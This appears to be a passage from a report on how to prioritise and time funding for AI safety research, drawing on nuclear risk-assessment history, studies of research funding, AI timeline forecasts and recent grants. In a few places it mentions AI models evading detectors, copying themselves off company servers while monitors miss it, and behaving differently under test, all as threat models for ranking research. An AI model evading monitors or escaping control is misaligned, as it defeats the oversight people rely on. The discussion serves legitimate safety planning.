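| A tool that finds hidden faults | The tool doesn't depend on how the fault got in | Plant one fault by several training methods and score the tool on each |
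| A lie detector | It recognises lying, and not the instruction to lie | Run it on answers where a model told to lie gave the truth |
| A fix for a known failure | Later training doesn't undo it | Apply the fix, train the model on an unrelated task, and score it again |
| An audit before release | Faults that matter in use show up in the audit | Run the audit on a model that has since caused an incident, with auditors who don't know which model it is |

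Most of these tests need only existing models and some computing time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $2 million project is worthless if its assumption is false, and that the assumption has a 50% chance of being true. A $50,000 test catches a false assumption 80% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 10% of the time. The test saves the funder an expected $800,000 on useless work, but has a 5% chance of leading her to reject a good project. If the assumption passes, her confidence in it should rise from 50% to about 82%.

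The check can't test assumptions that concern only systems far beyond today's, such as whether a detector would still work on a model that was trying to evade it and was better at evasion than any person. Researchers can run a weaker test by training a model to evade the detector, and drop methods that fail even that. Methods that pass could still fail against more capable models, so funding them remains a bet.

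## How other fields ranked research on disasters that had not happened

By 1975 about 50 large nuclear power plants were running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. So nuclear engineers couldn't use past disasters to decide which faults to study first. They developed several other ways of setting priorities, and a serious accident in 1979 tested one of them.

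### Building the probability from parts

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "trans-science" for questions that can be asked of science but that science can't answer. One of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Measuring it directly would require running roughly 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years and counting the accidents.

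In the same year the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of MIT to calculate that chance indirectly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016) describes earlier attempts that failed. In 1953 General Electric tried to work out accident probabilities for the reactors that made plutonium for weapons, but gave up after eight months, partly because its statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields. In the 1960s the AEC didn't believe a contractor's estimates, which were as low as 10⁻¹⁶ a year, or one major accident per reactor in about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

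Rasmussen's team of 60 spent three years and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's safety work, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The method has four steps:

1. Pick an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and ask in turn whether each safety system then works or fails. The branching paths form an event tree.
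2. For each safety system, start from its failure and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. This is a fault tree.
3. Put in the known failure rates of pumps, pipes and valves, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance staff make mistakes.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the paths that end with melted fuel.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which is enough to keep the fuel from melting, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so a burst pipe followed by the failure of both pumps melts the fuel once in 10 million reactor-years. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one mistake, such as the same faulty maintenance, disables both pumps. If one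 pump failure in ten is of this kind, both pumps fail about one time in 1,000, and a meltdown by this path is roughly ten times more likely.

The team added up all the paths and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The accident-free record at the time, about 200 reactor-years, could rule out only rates at least about 300 times higher. The list of paths, with a probability for each, was more useful to a funder than the total. The team found that small leaks, human error and "transients" (events that force a reactor to shut down) contributed more to the risk than people had thought. Designers had worried most about a large pipe suddenly breaking.

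The calculation depended on the physical fact that a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, so every accident path that mattered included melting fuel. The team admitted that it couldn't prove its list of paths was complete, and it refused to apply its figure to the reactors of the year 2000 because their design would be different.

### What the Lewis committee criticised

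After members of Congress complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Some had criticised the study and others had defended it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method was sound. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain the uncertainty was larger than the factor of five Rasmussen's team had claimed.

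The best example from Lewis and colleagues concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and it knew that a single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the answer is 10⁻¹². If, one time in a hundred, whatever disables one rod disables all of them, the answer is 10⁻⁶. The team didn't know which was right, so it multiplied the two and took the square root, which gives 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average of the two gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind", Lewis and colleagues wrote. They would have preferred a range to a single number.

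The committee was more relaxed about expert judgment. Racetrack odds are only opinions, but over many races they match the results closely because the people who set them have seen a lot of horses run. Rasmussen's engineers had similar experience with many of the individual steps in an accident, and nobody on the team offered a personal probability for a core melt as a whole. The committee worried about judgments made with no experience at all, such as the chance that the steel vessel around the core would burst. Most published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are of this kind. They are also opinions about the whole event, which Rasmussen's team avoided giving.

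The committee trusted the study's probabilities more for comparing accidents with each other than as absolute figures, and called the method the best available guide to what matters for reactor safety. It said the NRC had barely used the method. Three years after the study singled out transients, small leaks and human error, they were still getting too little attention in the agency's research programme and from its regulators.

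Comparisons are safer because an error that affects every path equally cancels out, as the overall probability of catastrophe often does when a funder compares two AI safety projects. But the control-rod error affected only one kind of accident, so it could have moved that accident far up or down the list.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress the agency's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It still allowed staff to compare accidents with one another, and told them to pay special attention to using the method to set research and inspection priorities. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, thought the criticism of the risk figure went too far. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor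 Safety Study* argues that the study probably overestimated the risk, and that if it underestimated it, it did so by a factor of less than four.

### What Three Mile Island showed

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A pump failed, and the backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but didn't close. The control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping, and they shut down pumps that the reactor needed.

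This was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident the team had warned about. They had also predicted that the containment building would keep most of the radioactivity in, and it did. But they hadn't foreseen this sequence of events. They had studied a reactor from a different manufacturer, and Bartel notes that their analysis contained no path in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps.

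The accident is mild evidence that the study's estimate of the melt rate was too low, at least for the plants of that time. The largest American reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years by 1978. The chance of a melt in that time is about 1.5% at the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and about 7% at the pessimistic end of its range, one per 4,000. One event can't settle the question, and a 1990 NRC analysis with 15 more years of data gave similar results, with somewhat lower risk.

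The NRC had the right priorities on paper for more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a relief valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Both the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, which reviewed eight investigations, similarly found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies and had considered most of them unimportant. A better ranking of research wouldn't have helped much, but rewritten operating instructions might have, and they would have cost very little.

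After the accident, national laboratories and the industry's institute ran research programmes on the gaps that the Lewis committee had found, such as earthquakes, fires and the reliability of human operators. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, argues in *The Reactor Safety Study* that the method also improved because people stopped using it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. AI companies that publish estimates of their own models' risks face the same sort of pressure as the AEC did.

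### Ranking by importance and ignorance

A full risk calculation is expensive and needs a lot of data. The NRC also has a cheaper tool for setting research priorities directly. NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes it as a systematic way to gather information from experts and rank its importance for a decision, such as which research to do.

The experts start with one accident in one kind of plant and choose a quantity that shows how severe it is, such as the temperature of the fuel. They list every physical process that could affect that quantity and rate each one for importance and for how well it is understood. In one exercise, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan rated importance as high, medium, low or not applicable, and the state of knowledge as known, partially known or unknown. Processes that are important and poorly understood come first for research.

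One real case concerns the pools of water in which plants store used fuel. The fuel keeps giving off heat for years, so it can overheat if the pool drains. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, had experts rank the processes involved, and NEA's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table* states that those with high importance and high uncertainty deserve further study. This is how one of them led to a research recommendation:

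| Step | What the experts considered |
|---|---|
| Accident | A storage pool loses its cooling or its water |
| Process | How well steam and air cool fuel that is partly or completely uncovered |
| Importance | High, because it decides whether the fuel overheats |
| State of knowledge | Highly uncertain |
| Recommendation | New large-scale experiments on uncovered fuel |

A half-empty pool may be no safer than an empty one, because the remaining water can block the air that would otherwise rise through the fuel from below. NEA recommended large-scale experiments because small ones may not reproduce such flows.

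The ranking table moves a poorly understood problem up, whereas the expert survey of AI safety research could mark the same problem down for tractability. Neither rule is right on its own. The table doesn't account for cost or for whether an experiment could settle the question, so an unanswerable question could stay at the top for decades. A funder could use the table to decide which problems matter and then judge tractability only for those.

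The table can be drawn up before the machine is finished, which makes it more promising for AI than the full risk calculation. Ball and Fisher summarised one for a gas-cooled reactor still at the conceptual stage. Panels rated processes in five areas, including graphite and high-temperature materials. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the purpose was to tell the NRC what research it would need before licensing the plant.

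The NRC has also used the table when old test results turned out not to apply to new conditions. Regulators had extrapolated from tests of fuel that had produced a modest amount of energy to fuel that stayed in the reactor longer. When it became clear that other processes were at work in heavily used fuel, NRC staff began new research and set up a panel to rank those processes. AI safety researchers similarly worry that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. However, nuclear researchers can already make heavily used fuel and put it in a test reactor, while the AI models of most concern may not exist yet.

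An AI version of the table might start with a model trying to copy itself off a company's servers. The rows would be processes such as the model recognising a test, a monitor missing the attempt, or staff responding too slowly. Experts would rate steps in an accident rather than whole research areas such as interpretability, which might make it a little harder for them to favour their own field. The table would still contain only processes that someone on the panel had thought of.

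### Scoring incidents as precursors

Davis-Besse shows why regulators should also rank what has already gone wrong. In 1979 the NRC started its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which ranks incidents by conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that an incident would have gone on to damage the core, given the failures that happened.

In an invented example, a plant loses power from the grid and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The analysts treat both failures as certain, since they happened, and use the fault trees to estimate the chance of further failures. If the second generator fails one time in 50, and staff can't restore power in time in one of ten such cases, the incident scores 1 in 500. A more dramatic failure at another plant with four working backups might score 1 in a million. The first incident deserves more research, even if nobody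 outside the plant noticed it.

Of the 165 event reports that nuclear plants filed in 2024, analysts screened out 141 and examined the remaining 24 as potential accident precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

Nobody can score the 2026 break-ins by AI agents this way, but investigators could record which safeguards failed and which held in each incident, then rank the incidents by how few held. This would be crude, because two weak safeguards can protect less than one strong one, but it would stop a funder from ranking incidents by press coverage. The reports would also help show how many minor incidents occur for each break-in, which is hard to know because the public mostly hears of AI incidents when a company or a victim discloses one.

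### Weinberg's criteria for choosing between fields

The nuclear methods compare faults within one technology, and don't help a government choose between, say, reactors and biology. Weinberg had addressed that choice in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), nine years before he wrote about trans-science. American science budgets were then growing too fast for governments to keep funding everything.

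Weinberg proposed two internal criteria, which experts in a field can judge: whether the field is ripe for progress and whether its researchers are competent. He also proposed three external criteria: the field's practical usefulness (technological merit), its value to society (social merit), and its contribution to neighboring sciences (scientific merit). He gave the external criteria more weight and thought people outside a field should have a say in them, since nearly every group of scientists considers its own subject ripe and its own colleagues competent. When he compared five fields, molecular biology did very well, while high-energy physics did poorly because its results had little bearing on other sciences or human welfare. Weinberg was not a neutral judge, since he ran a nuclear laboratory and nuclear energy was one of the five fields.

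Weinberg's ripeness is close to tractability and his social merit is close to importance, two of the three criteria usually used to rank AI safety research. He has no criterion for the third, neglectedness, probably because he was dividing one public budget between large fields and not looking for gaps that others had left. His scientific merit has no counterpart among the three. A funder who used it would give more credit to research that is valuable even if the catastrophe never comes, such as a theory of how training shapes a neural network, than to a test that works only on this year's models.

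Weinberg's external criteria also give a reason for caution about the expert survey, in which specialists rated both the importance and the tractability of areas close to their own work. By his argument, specialists should judge whether a problem is ripe for study, and people from neighbouring fields should help judge whether it matters.

### Looking for earlier cases

Another approach is to look for people in the past who acted early against a new danger. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, searched for such cases in *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). Rick Korzekwa, a researcher there, spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, scored each from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and took a weighted average of the scores.

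The number of years between the action and the danger counted for 20 of the 44 points. A lack of feedback while people worked on the problem counted for 10, and the need for a complicated prediction counted for 5. The other nine points went to the novelty of the threat, its severity, a lack of concern among other scientists, and how specific the solution was to that threat. A high score therefore means that a case resembles AI safety as pessimists see it, not that the effort succeeded.

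| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research secret (comparison case) | 7.24 |
| Early warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe, encryption that quantum computers can't break | 6.80 |
| Preparation for severe solar storms | 6.74 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 |
| Protecting bananas from Panama disease | 6.12 |
| Asilomar Conference on genetic engineering (comparison case) | 5.70 |
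| American reaction to the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union | 3.22 |

In AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, Korzekwa found no clear new example among 20 cases, though he thought six might qualify if somebody studied them properly. Szilárd remained the best example. According to the report, he patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Most other scientists weren't interested for at least five years.

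The cases differed most from AI safety in how much feedback people got along the way. The average score for lack of feedback was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Even the people who prepared New Orleans for a storm like Hurricane Katrina had earlier hurricanes to learn from. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common, in which case AI safety researchers will get more of it than they expect, or that AI may really be unusual. The first explanation is a reason to favour research that people can test and correct as they go, and the second is a reason to favour theory. The 2026 break-ins are some evidence for the first, since they showed developers a real failure before any catastrophe, though we can't tell from them whether the worst failures will also start small.

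The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and its scores are rough. One person assigned them all, and his high estimate for a case was on average 80% above his low one. The totals also depend heavily on the weights. A lead of 20 years instead of 10 adds about 1.1 points, as much as the gap between the scores for Szilárd and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody knows when Szilárd expected the bomb, so the length of his lead is a guess.

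If an early effort worked so well that the danger never appeared, historians may have forgotten the effort or decided that the danger was imaginary. False alarms and disasters that people failed to prevent are easier to find, so even a much longer list of cases would be a poor way to estimate how often early research succeeds.

### The asteroid test

Asteroid defence also deals with a catastrophe that nobody has recorded, but its researchers could test the remedy. In September 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft of just under 600 kilograms into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid and posed no danger to Earth. The impact cut the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit, previously 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 32 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as its minimum for success.

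When a spacecraft hits an asteroid, it throws rock backwards, and the recoil adds to the push. The test measured how much, which researchers couldn't work out by calculation alone because it depends on what the asteroid is made of. On Dimorphos, the total push was roughly 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have given, although this figure depends on the moonlet's mass, which a European probe is due to measure after it arrives in late 2026. A ranking table would have listed the recoil as important and poorly understood. NASA could study it at full size because Dimorphos is as big as an asteroid that could destroy a city.

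AI safety researchers can also test remedies, but not at full scale. An equivalent of the asteroid test would require a system capable of causing a catastrophe and a sure way to prevent it from doing so, and finding such a way is most of the problem they are trying to solve.

### What is missing for AI

Rasmussen's method needs a design that stays the same for long enough to study. His team analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues objected even to that, because many reactors lacked an automatic pump shutdown that had cut the calculated risk of one kind of accident tenfold in the reactor studied. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so an analysis that took three years would describe a model no longer in use. A finding about one generation of models can also reverse in the next.

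The method also needs failure rates for the parts. Engineers have watched thousands of valves and know roughly how often one sticks, but nobody can list parts of a neural network that work or fail separately. The safeguards around a model are more like reactor components, because researchers can stage attacks and count how often a monitor, a permission check or a human reviewer misses one. These counts are useful, but they may not match failure rates in real use, because a highly capable model, unlike a valve, might behave differently during a test.

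Finally, ranking research with a fault tree requires agreement on how the accident would happen. For reactors, the main danger is melted fuel. For AI, some researchers fear a model that copies itself and escapes, while others fear that people will gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. A tree built for the first danger would not cover the second. Even nuclear engineers had trouble identifying which causes mattered. The Reactor Safety Study judged that earthquakes and fires added very little to the risk, but the Lewis committee, which reviewed it, wasn't convinced. At Fukushima in 2011, emergency power survived an earthquake, but a tsunami then knocked it out, and three reactor cores melted.

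The Lewis committee said analysts can still draw the tree when the data are inadequate, as long as they state the limits of what they know and nobody presses them to put numbers on things that can't be quantified. An AI safety funder could usefully commission a tree for one accident, such as a model copying itself out of a company's servers, and leave most of the probabilities blank. The tree would show where several safeguards depend on the same assumption, like the two pumps with the same faulty maintenance. The funder could then fund research on those points first, however likely the accident is.

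## How long support should last

After choosing a line of research, a funder still has to decide how many years to fund it and what would make her stop. Long commitments encourage researchers to take bigger risks, because their salaries don't depend on next year's results. But if dangerous AI systems arrive in three years, a project that takes six to produce useful results will probably be too late, which is a reason to fund quicker work. There is some evidence about how much secure funding helps, but estimates of how much time is left are mostly opinion.

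### What secure funding did for biologists

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and strongly advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put most of his effort into it anyway. He has said he would have lost his funding if he hadn't produced strong data before the grant ran out. He had the data within four years, and the next set of reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

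*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce two ways of funding life scientists. A standard NIH grant pays for one specified project, typically for three years, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American nonprofit, chooses people instead of projects and usually appoints them for five years. Its scientists can abandon an idea that isn't working, the first review is lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets two more years of funding while looking for other support.

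These terms match a theory by Manso, one of the three economists. In it, a funder who wants people to explore should tolerate early failure, reward later success and give feedback. It also helps if the funder commits in advance not to end support after a bad start, even if ending it would look sensible at the time.

The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. Those prizes are small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. The HHMI scientists already had more than twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the prizewinners. The economists therefore gave extra weight to prizewinners whose publications, NIH funding and other characteristics resembled those of HHMI candidates. They left out four HHMI scientists who were too successful to match and 45 prizewinners with almost no chance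 of appointment. For the main estimates, they compared the change in each scientist's output so that fixed differences in talent would cancel out.

HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more papers, 55% more papers in the most-cited 5%, and 97% more in the most-cited 1%. The scientists also had about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. The theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if HHMI simply picked people who were good at everything. The 97% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 215% based on the paper's standard error.

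The two groups published at much the same rate for the first three years, and a gap appeared only after four to five years. This suggests that a two-year grant is unlikely to produce the same benefit.

HHMI didn't choose scientists at random, and its judges may be skilled at spotting people who were about to do something new anyway. HHMI investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. HHMI's support combined a long term with freedom, expert feedback and a lenient first review, so the comparison can't show what a longer term would do on its own. Azoulay and colleagues add that their results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that the feedback might get worse if HHMI grew a lot. An AI safety funder with several equally good applicants could test the effect of length directly by assigning them two-year or five-year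 terms at random.

### When each kind of work is worth most

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, wrote a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project called *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argued that the value of an hour of work depends greatly on when somebody does it, and that the best time differs between kinds of work.

Research on a specific problem is worth more when it is done later. Someone who spends a decade on one version of a distant danger may find that it was the wrong version, or that other people would have solved it anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

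Other work is worth more if it comes early. The sooner a field changes direction or people are trained, the longer the benefits last. When recruits go on to recruit others, their number can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought an early hour spent on this could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has stages that people can't do in parallel, which is a reason to start early, though he was least sure of this reason. He recommended a decade of work on direction, training and growth, with more of the research on specific risks in the decades after that.

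Coefficient Giving's early grants roughly followed this pattern. When it began funding the field over a decade ago, it mainly paid for talent pipelines and young research centres, and gave them a lot of freedom. The training programme MATS came out of that period. But it's hard to build a field without any research to work on. A reader of Ord's essay objected that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had already allowed for some early research for this reason.

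Ord's 2014 schedule assumed that most of the risk was decades away. He cited a survey of experts with a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. The decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024, and researchers can now experiment on systems that at least resemble the ones they fear. By his own argument, more of the money should now go to direct research. How much more depends on how long is left, and forecasters disagree about that:

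| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving of Resolution | Full-blown superintelligence | Two to three years, though 10–20 is possible |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, of the *AI 2027* scenario | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the speed of scientific progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
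| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Irving gave his estimate in a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026). The other three come from March 2026, when Ord returned to the question in *Broad Timelines*. Some of the spread arises because the four men are forecasting different things, but most of it is real disagreement. The range within each man's forecast is as striking as the differences between them. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, still gives a one in ten chance to a date more than about 25 years away.

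Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range of possible arrival dates. He thinks there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. He worries that governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on one. In July he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that work aimed at an early arrival has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected blanket advice to do only that work.

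Some slow work costs more or achieves less if it starts late, so funders can't always put it off without loss. Training a cohort of mathematicians takes six years, for example, and can't be finished if only two remain. The argument for delay is that funders can pay for quick work now and turn to slow work later if there is time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* grants part of this, since people who do urgent research now could move on to other problems.

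### A two-year and a six-year project

Suppose two projects cost the same. The first takes two years and does 10 units of good, and the second takes six years and does 15. Either is worthless if dangerous systems arrive before it finishes. If they arrive within two years, both projects fail, so the comparison depends only on what happens after that. If they haven't arrived by year two, the first project does 10 units of good and the second does an expected 15 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that they arrive in the next four years. The six-year project is better if p is less than one third.

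Kokotajlo's forecast puts the chance at 28% by January 2029 and 63% by January 2033, close to the dates when projects starting now would end. The chance that it happens by the second date if it hasn't by the first is therefore p = (63 − 28)/(100 − 28), or about 49%. Interpolating linearly between Ord's published figures gives roughly 10% and 27% for the same dates, so p is about 19%.

| p | Two-year project | Six-year project |
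|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 13.5 |
| 19% (Ord) | 10 | 12.2 |
| 33% | 10 | 10 |
| 49% (Kokotajlo) | 10 | 7.7 |

Ord should therefore fund the six-year project and Kokotajlo the two-year one, even if they agree completely about the quality of both.

Expecting the danger sooner doesn't always favor the quicker project. If someone thinks the systems have a 60% chance of arriving within two years and a 70% chance of arriving within six, p is only 25%, and the six-year project comes first again. If the systems arrive within two years, neither project helps, and if they don't, there is probably enough time for the longer one. Quick projects gain most when people expect the danger in three to six years.

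The example also assumes the long project is useless until it is complete. If it delivered 4 of its 15 units after two years, say as a method that companies could use, it would stay ahead until p reached about 45%, and on Kokotajlo's forecast the two projects would be almost level. So a funder who wants to support slow research but fears an early arrival can ask for usable results along the way. This suits some subjects better than others, since a half-finished proof, for example, is often useless.

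### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far to Resolution, a nonprofit seeking theoretical reasons to trust AI systems before anyone trains a superhuman one. The research is slow, and the man leading it expects superintelligence in two to three years. Resolution hopes AI systems will do enough of the work to finish it in time.

According to Resolution, $108 million of the grant is a firm base and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The announcement doesn't mention how many years the money should last.

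Resolution's staffing plan allows a rough estimate of how long its money will last. In its launch post, Resolution planned for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, which carried a job advertisement for it, reported that it was approaching 30. If the number grows steadily from 30 to 60 over two years and then stays there, and each person costs $1 million a year including computing, the base lasts about 2.3 years and the full $160 million about 3.2. At half that cost, they last about 4.1 and 5.8 years. The shorter estimates look more likely, since Resolution promises to pay well above nonprofit norms and to buy a lot of computing. They fit Irving's forecast quite well, and are shorter than the time the HHMI scientists needed before their work pulled ahead.

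The published conditions measure whether Resolution can grow. It could hire 60 good people, need the computers and collect the whole $160 million without proving anything useful. It is sensible to release money as an organisation becomes able to spend it, but these conditions don't assess the research.

If that judgment comes, it will be when Resolution asks for more money. It intends to raise larger sums from several funders once it can "demonstrate success with semiautomated alignment theory and empirics". The launch post set an initial target of $100–150 million and said the organisation should prepare to raise at least ten times as much, or at least $1 billion, if it could show it was successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel. Neither document defines success, and the number of investigations running at once measures activity, not results. The grant agreement may contain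 stricter tests that neither party has published.

Relying on one funder is also risky. Resolution's other possible donors include the OpenAI Foundation and people who would become rich when Anthropic lists its shares, but none of that money is certain.

Irving's team previously ran the Alignment Project, whose total budget is less than a third of Resolution's base. Its awards were typically £1 million or less. Small awards are easy to end, because a funder with 60 of them can drop one and keep the rest. But they also give researchers little security, and few people would leave a permanent job for one.

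### Coefficient Giving's change of pace

The Resolution grant was one of several signs that Coefficient Giving had changed how it works. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its total funding for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, a wider category than the technical grants. The total was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

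The grants have become larger and quicker to approve. Most of the grants above $20 million in this part of the organisation's history were made in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematical AI safety went through 12 days after the first conversation.

The head of this grantmaking gives two reasons. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The second is that more philanthropic money may be coming, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well, so money now is worth more than money in two years. This is Ord's growth argument with a shorter deadline. Coefficient Giving also thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer. A team under Claire Zabel plans specifically for an early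 arrival, while the other teams cover a range of dates.

The terms it describes are still fairly short. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, about twice the $36 million that Stan reported, which may be one year's share. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. These are the lengths of some of the arrangements in this report:

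| Arrangement | Length |
|---|---|
| HHMI appointment | Usually five years, then a review |
| Standard NIH grant | Typically three years |
| Epoch AI's 2026 renewal | Three years |
| Redwood Research's 2026 funding | Two years |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals | Six months to two years |

Only the HHMI appointment is as long as the lag in Azoulay and colleagues' data. A two-year grant feels more secure if the grantee expects a renewal, and Coefficient Giving has supported several of these groups for years. But a funder's plans can change quickly. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year, and by September that giving was on course to nearly triple. Its giving could also fall that quickly, so it matters to a grantee whether a promise is in writing.

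Longer grants could save staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is its main constraint. Every two-year grant needs another decision before the two years are up. A funder short of staff could decide quickly and promise more years, provided she has agreed on what would end the support early.

### What should end support

An ordinary failed project ends when somebody notices that the problem is still there. In AI safety, a year can pass without a catastrophe whether the research is useful or not, so a funder needs some other reason to stop. The obvious one is a missed milestone, but that works well only if good research shows results early.

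A hypothetical funder supports 100 six-year programmes, of which 20 are sound and 80 will come to nothing. After two years, 30% of the sound programmes have an impressive result, and so do 10% of the others, by luck. After four years, the shares are 80% and 20%. The funder ends every programme that has no impressive result at the review.

| Rule | Sound programmes completed | Programme-years paid for | Sound programmes per 100 years paid for |
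|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 600 | 3.3 |
| Review after two years | 6 | 256 | 2.3 |
| Review after four years | 16 | 464 | 3.4 |

The early review saves a lot of money, but it ends 14 of the 20 sound programmes and does worse per year of funding than no review. The later review is only slightly better than no review. If 60% of the sound programmes had visible results after two years, the early review would be the best of the three, at 4.3. The right date for a milestone therefore depends on how soon good work in that subject produces visible results. Tests of dangerous abilities can do so within months, but nobody has enough experience with alignment theory to say how long it takes.

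In the 1990s, HHMI made an investigator's first review mild and the second one serious. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, so roughly 61% passed both. A scientist's publications clearly affected the second decision but had no detectable effect on the first. This is probably the best working model for slow research, although a funder who agrees with Irving won't expect to reach the second review.

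Outside review needs people who can judge the work and have no stake in it. HHMI barred its own researchers from the panels and asked each candidate for only five papers, so that a long list of minor ones wouldn't help. AI safety is a smaller field, and Coefficient Giving pays for so much of it that many qualified reviewers depend on its money. Theoretical work is easier to review because mathematicians and cryptographers from outside the field can check whether a proof is correct, and could also say how far its assumptions are from how companies train models. Those questions are narrower than whether the research deserves another $50 million, and reviewers are more likely to agree on the answers.

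The last kind of stopping rule ends support when a result refutes the approach. This is hard to apply to Resolution, which would count a fundamental obstacle as a useful finding. Irving told Reed that such an obstacle could justify slowing AI development or ruling out an unsafe way of training. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, also treats proofs of impossibility as part of its output. It says that such a result "may show that a problem must be reformulated". Since a problem can always be reformulated, the result need not end the work.

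A result that would end support for a line of research has to test one specific version of the idea by a set date. Resolution's work on debate depends on training reaching the honest outcome that the theory predicts. A funder and Resolution could agree in advance to move the debate money to another line of research if small models hadn't reached that outcome by the end of 2028, under assumptions both had written down. The people working on debate wouldn't have to leave. Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors substantial freedom over their own areas, so it could close one area without closing the organisation.

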